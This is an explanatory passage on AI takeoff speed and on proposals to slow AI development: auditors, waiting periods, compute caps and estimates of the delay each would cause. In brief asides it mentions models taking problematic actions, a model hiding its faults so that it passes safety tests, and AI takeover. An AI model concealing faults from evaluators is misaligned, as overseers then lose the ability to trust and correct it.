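| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | Machines vastly better at every profession | 10% chance within 2 years, 60% within 30 |

Christiano's and Erdil's intervals begin today, so they combine the wait for human-level AI with the length of the takeoff. Erdil's interval, for example, is consistent with a quick takeoff that begins in the late 2030s.

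### Why a fast takeoff is more dangerous

A fast takeoff leaves less time to find and correct mistakes. Suppose a company needs three months to notice, understand and fix a fault in a new model. A ten-year takeoff would allow 40 rounds of correction, but a six-month takeoff would allow only two. If each model helped train a successor every month, the fault could affect three more generations before the company fixed the first model.

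Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were already investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused harm.

Governments are slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's main AI law in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. If a law proposed at the start of a one-year takeoff took as long, the takeoff would be over before the law came into force. GovAI lists AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and large-scale job losses among the risks that could arrive faster than society can adapt.

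Faster progress also turns a lead of a few months into a much larger difference in ability. GovAI warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict, since a country that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to act early. Actually gaining such a lead could weaken the checks that companies, states and branches of government place on one another.

Christiano adds that a company may be unable to slow down once it sees a problem. If it held back a very powerful model for safety reasons, someone might steal the model or the methods for building it. The company would then have given up its lead without keeping the technology out of dangerous hands. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets.

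All this would matter less if safety research sped up as much as everything else. If AI made it ten times faster, a one-year takeoff would allow ten years' worth of safety research. AI companies plan to use AI for this work, but progress in safety is harder to measure reliably than progress in capabilities. A model that hides its faults may do as well on a safety test as a model without any, and the AI doing the research may have the same faults as the AI it is studying. Christiano expects better methods of grading AI's work to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

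In his 2005 talk, Vinge wrote that it was "very difficult to muster optimism about a hard takeoff". He thought one might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as an accidental marketing triumph, or at the climax of an arms race. He still put more hope in intelligence amplification than in a ban on research. He thought amplification might not slow the transition, but could help researchers keep up and exercise some control. His friend Mike Gannis objected that enhanced humans would still have the violent instincts they evolved with, whereas people could design machines without them. Vinge accepted that this was a real danger.

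A slow takeoff has dangers too. More companies and countries would have time to catch up with the leader, and each might take risks to stay in the race. People would also have longer to become dependent on AI. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described people gradually delegating work to AI until they could no longer take it back. Safety rules would be easier to agree on in a short transition, because only a few companies would be involved, whereas after twenty years there might be dozens.

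But a fast takeoff wouldn't prevent this loss of influence. Companies and armies would still have reasons to replace staff with machines, and could do so sooner. A slower takeoff is therefore safer only if people use the extra time to make rules and keep the ability to enforce them.

### Attempts to slow it down

GovAI published a paper on 28 September 2026 whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that a year's worth of advances might take only weeks, but said this was far from certain, because shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it. Once such an explosion begins, however, they wrote that "the window for action may close".

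They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require regular reports on how much research AI does and how fast its abilities are growing. They also propose limiting how fast those abilities grow, but the inspections have to come first because nobody can enforce the limit without measuring that growth. Their other proposals include doing research on isolated computer networks and having a way to shut down dangerous experiments. Countries would develop verification tools before they needed them, so that each could slow down under an agreement without fear of falling behind.

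On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. He presented the announcement as the second part of a September essay that had called for slower AI development, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the start moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei proposed that the law require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

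In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated how far each measure would delay its milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Source of the estimate | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
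| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |

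The six-week delay has a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and existing models can still look for better algorithms and run smaller experiments. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given. If that model would have made research 5% faster, getting it six weeks later sets research back by about 5% of six weeks, or two days.

The late start also lets Anthropic use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of work makes training about 14% more efficient. A run that would have taken three months could then reach the same result about a week and a half sooner. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but a much larger effect would require the research itself to stop.

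Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model and successive models may differ more during a takeoff. If a new model would double the speed of research, a 60-day wait loses 30 days of progress at the new speed. But Gould and Bostock's 126 days equal only about two full waits, since companies keep working with a slightly older model each time. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day version to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog.

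The estimate of two to three days measures only how long the delay postpones dangerous AI. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could be worth more than the small postponement suggests, depending on what the company achieves.

Limiting the computing power available for research would slow progress more directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, and that independent auditors verify this. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they say would probably still be too little to prevent a takeover. In their example, the cap cuts the share of a company's compute used for research from 64% to 15%. By the equation Tadepalli used to study Anthropic's acceleration, that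 cut would roughly halve the pace of software progress. If AI researchers could easily make do with fewer experiments, though, the cap would slow progress much less.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help, but less than other measures, partly because companies could game the metric. Pachocki noted that the limits would miss advances outside pretraining. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 showed that this gap is serious.

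Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone could not last long enough. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that if safety will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China now.
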